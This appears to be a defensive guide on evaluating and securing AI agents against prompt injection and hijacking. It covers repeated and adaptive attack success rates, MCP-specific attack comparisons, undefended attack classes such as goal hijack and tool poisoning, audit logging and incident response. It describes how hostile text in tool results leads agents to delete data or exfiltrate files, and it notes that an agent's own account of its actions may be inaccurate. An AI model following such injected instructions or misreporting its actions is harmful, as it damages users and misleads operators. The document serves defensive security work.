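An average success rate can combine harmless and disastrous outcomes. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes its tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The mildest of the attackers' five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The average did not show that running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and very harmful.

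An attack with a low success rate can become likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 99.3% for 500.

Real attack attempts are not independent, because the same weakness or strength affects all of them. Suppose two agents are each tested in 100 scenarios and both fail 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario. The second always fails in one scenario and never in the other 99. If an attacker picks a scenario at random and tries it 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% against the first agent and 1% against the second. If the attacker tries each scenario once, the chance is still 63% against the first agent but 100% against the second.

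CAISI's results look more like a mixture of the two. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to practically 100%. The gap between the actual and predicted rates is smaller for Claude Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its rates as 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for 15, compared with 7.2% if the 15 attempts were independent. The simple formula is a useful warning about repeated attacks, but a tester who needs the actual figure has to repeat the attack.

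Attackers also learn from their failures. *IterInject* (2026) tested an automated attacker that revises its text, using 248 cases on each of four models. The attacker succeeded in 635 of the 992 cases (64%), and in 616 of those its first version had failed. Testers who tried only the first version would have measured a success rate of 1.9%. In CAISI's experiment, attacks written for the particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on tasks the testers had not used to develop the attacks.

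An operator can save some testing work by reusing attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. If a company switches to a cheaper model, the attacks that worked on its old one are good first tests. Resisting attacks developed on a weak model is poor evidence that a system would withstand a strong attacker.

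An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the share of normal tasks that the agent still completes, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%.

### How much MCP adds to the risk

*Breaking the Protocol*, published in January 2026, compared the same attacks made through MCP and through direct calls. Maloyan and Namiot adapted 710 of its 847 scenarios from existing security benchmarks and wrote the other 137 themselves.

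They then repeated the attacks with AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a resource, such as a file | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

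With one compromised server among several, the attack success rate also rose with the number of servers, reaching 78.3% with five.

The paper gives the increase as 23–41%, but these are percentage points, and the differences in its results range from 16.6 to 41.6. If the overall MCP rate includes sampling, which has no counterpart among direct calls, the two overall rates are not quite comparable. Compared with the rates published by the benchmarks' developers, the increase is only 7 to 15 points. The hosts may also have contributed to the difference, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that connecting several servers through MCP made attacks easier in 2024, but weak evidence of how much of the increase was due to the protocol itself.

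AttestMCP would change the protocol in four main ways:

- Each server would need a signed certificate listing its capabilities, issued by a company that makes MCP hosts.
- Each message would carry a signature, a time and a one-time number, so that nobody could alter it or send it again later.
- Sampling requests would name the server that wrote them.
- Data could pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

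These checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, far less than a model takes to answer. The bigger drawback may be that agents complete fewer tasks. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before data passes between servers. In a separate test of this setting, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. The 8.7% in the table instead matches the result for a strict ban on such transfers, under which agents completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 94.2% without isolation. The headline reduction to 12.4% may therefore depend on a setting that few users would accept. Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users read every permission request carefully, and they did not test attacks designed to get past AttestMCP.

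The July 2026 version has overtaken only part of their analysis, judging by Model Context Protocol's list of changes.

| Finding from January 2026 | Position under version 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|
| Servers declare their own capabilities and nobody verifies them | Still true, although servers now do this through a `server/discover` request instead of an opening handshake |
| A server can send prompts to the host's model on its own initiative | Overtaken. A server can ask for sampling only in answer to a client's request, and sampling is deprecated |
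| The host may treat a server's prompt like one from the user | Still possible while sampling works, though the host can now tell which call led to it |
| Messages have no signatures or protection against replay | Still true |
| Text from one server can influence calls to another | Still true |

The new version eliminates the risk of unsolicited server prompts, as Akamai says, but only on connections that use it. A host that also supports older servers may still accept such prompts from them. The rates were measured on models from 2024, so an operator who wants a current figure has to repeat the comparison with their own host and model.

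### Attacks that existing products miss

A test plan should include attacks that no installed product is meant to stop. In April 2026 Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 49 attacks with 13 defences built for MCP, including scanners, gateways and runtime monitors. They counted an attack as covered if a defence was in a position to detect, block or limit it, but they did not test whether it did.

Eleven of the 13 defences covered tool poisoning, but at least eight attacks had no defence at any layer. The last column below lists suggested controls that are not among the 13 defences.

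| Attack without a defence | What happens | Control to try |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the model believes the task to be | A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text |
| Control-flow hijack | A false result makes the agent skip a check or call a different tool | The same fixed plan |
| Semantic misalignment | The model thinks it is obeying the user but does something broader or riskier | Narrow permissions for each task |
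| Resource type confusion | A hostile file passes for a log or documentation | Labels that record where data came from |
| Agent communication poisoning | Hostile text travels in a message between agents | Separate fields for instructions and data |
| Resource overload | The agent makes endless or very expensive calls | Limits on calls, time and spending |
| Binary payload delivery | A tool delivers a harmful program | A sandbox that doesn't run downloaded files |
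| Slash command overlap | Two servers offer a command with the same name | The server's name in front of each command |

More can be done about the gaps than the count suggests. The comparison left out CaMeL and FIDES, which address several of these attacks, and ordinary spending limits don't require an MCP product.

Coverage was also low for the host and the network connection. The best defence covered 38% of the attacks that the host should stop. According to the paper's text, only one defence has any coverage at the network layer, but the paper's table lists partial coverage for two more, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The threat classes of the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) are a useful second checklist because they also include conventional flaws.

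### Linking a call to the text behind it

Suppose Alice's company discovers that her agent has deleted the customer table. The server's log shows a valid call with Alice's token. To find out why the agent made that call, an investigator also needs the host's records.

The NSA recommends logging every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It found that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only basic operational data. Four kinds of record would let the investigator work backwards from the deletion:

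| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Tool result | Task ID, time, server, tool, the text's author if known, a protected copy of the text and its hash |
| Model step | Model version and a list of the results in the context at that moment |
| Tool call | Exact arguments, the principal, and the rule or person that allowed the call |
| Outcome | The server's answer and whatever it changed or sent |

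Investigators can trace the deletion to the model step that requested it, and from there to the results the model had read, including the bug report that recommended clearing the table. A hash can confirm that the stored copy of the report is unchanged, but nobody can recover the text from the hash alone, and the attacker may have since edited the original.

This still doesn't prove that the bug report caused the deletion, because the model read everything else in the context too. The investigator can rerun the step with dummy tools, several times with the report and several times without it. If the agent requests the deletion only when the report is present, the report is very probably the cause.

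Matching records from different programs requires a shared identifier. Version 2026-07-28 documents how to carry one in a request's `_meta` field, using the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests between programs. The host can use the same trace ID for a whole task, and each server can copy it into its own log. The shared ID is more useful now that the protocol has no sessions. A load balancer can send successive requests to different copies of a server, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains in its release candidate announcement, and those copies may keep separate logs. Because the client chooses the trace ID, the ID helps to sort records but does not prove who made a call.

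Token passthrough can break this chain, which is one reason Model Context Protocol guidance gives for forbidding it.

Complete logs are also worth stealing, because they contain handles. On a server without sign-in, someone who reads the log could take over every live basket or browser recorded in it.

The host should therefore replace each handle with a keyed hash before writing the record. The same handle always produces the same value, so the investigator can still follow it from call to call. An ordinary hash would not protect a handle with six random characters, because an attacker could quickly hash all 2.2 billion possibilities and compare the results with the log. The host should leave access tokens and passwords out of the log entirely.

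The agent should be able to add records to the log but not change or delete them. If an investigator asks another agent to summarise the log, that agent will read the attacker's instructions and may follow them, so it should have no tools that can change or send anything.

### What to do after an attack

The order of the response steps matters because a running agent can undo some of the later ones, for example by signing in again or restoring a deleted configuration entry.

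1. **Stop the agent.** Close the host, its helper agents and any local servers, and cancel long-running tasks on remote servers, which may continue after the host closes. Disconnecting the machine from the network first can stop data from leaving while someone copies the logs and the current context.
2. **Revoke tokens and handles.** Do this from a clean machine, at the service that issued them, because deleting a local copy leaves the credential valid. Include refresh tokens, which can obtain new access tokens, and the keys that the server held for other services. If a hostile local server ran without a sandbox, replace every credential it could have read.
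3. **Remove the server.** Keep a copy for the investigation, then delete the program and its configuration entry on every machine that used it. Clear the launcher's cache too, since Corelight's held 19 builds of a single release. If the hostile text came through an honest server, as in Alice's case, remove the text and leave the server disconnected until the agent is safe to restart.
4. **Search for remnants.** Check saved memories, instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, startup commands, the address used for the model, and files shared with other agents. Look for access that the attacker created in connected services as well, such as the login keys that Mittwald's customers had to look for after the breach there.
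5. **Review what was sent.** Compare the agent's tool calls with the records of the email, storage and code services it used. The tool calls alone are not enough, since they would not have shown the blind copies in the Postmark case.

In a large incident, a second person can begin the last step immediately, because people whose data leaked may need to act quickly. The operator should not rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

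Before reconnecting the agent, the operator should repeat the attack with dummy data and add it to the regular tests. If the fix was a rule in code, one blocked call shows that the rule works. If it was a new model or a better prompt, the operator needs to run the attack hundreds of times and include some reworded versions of the attack text.
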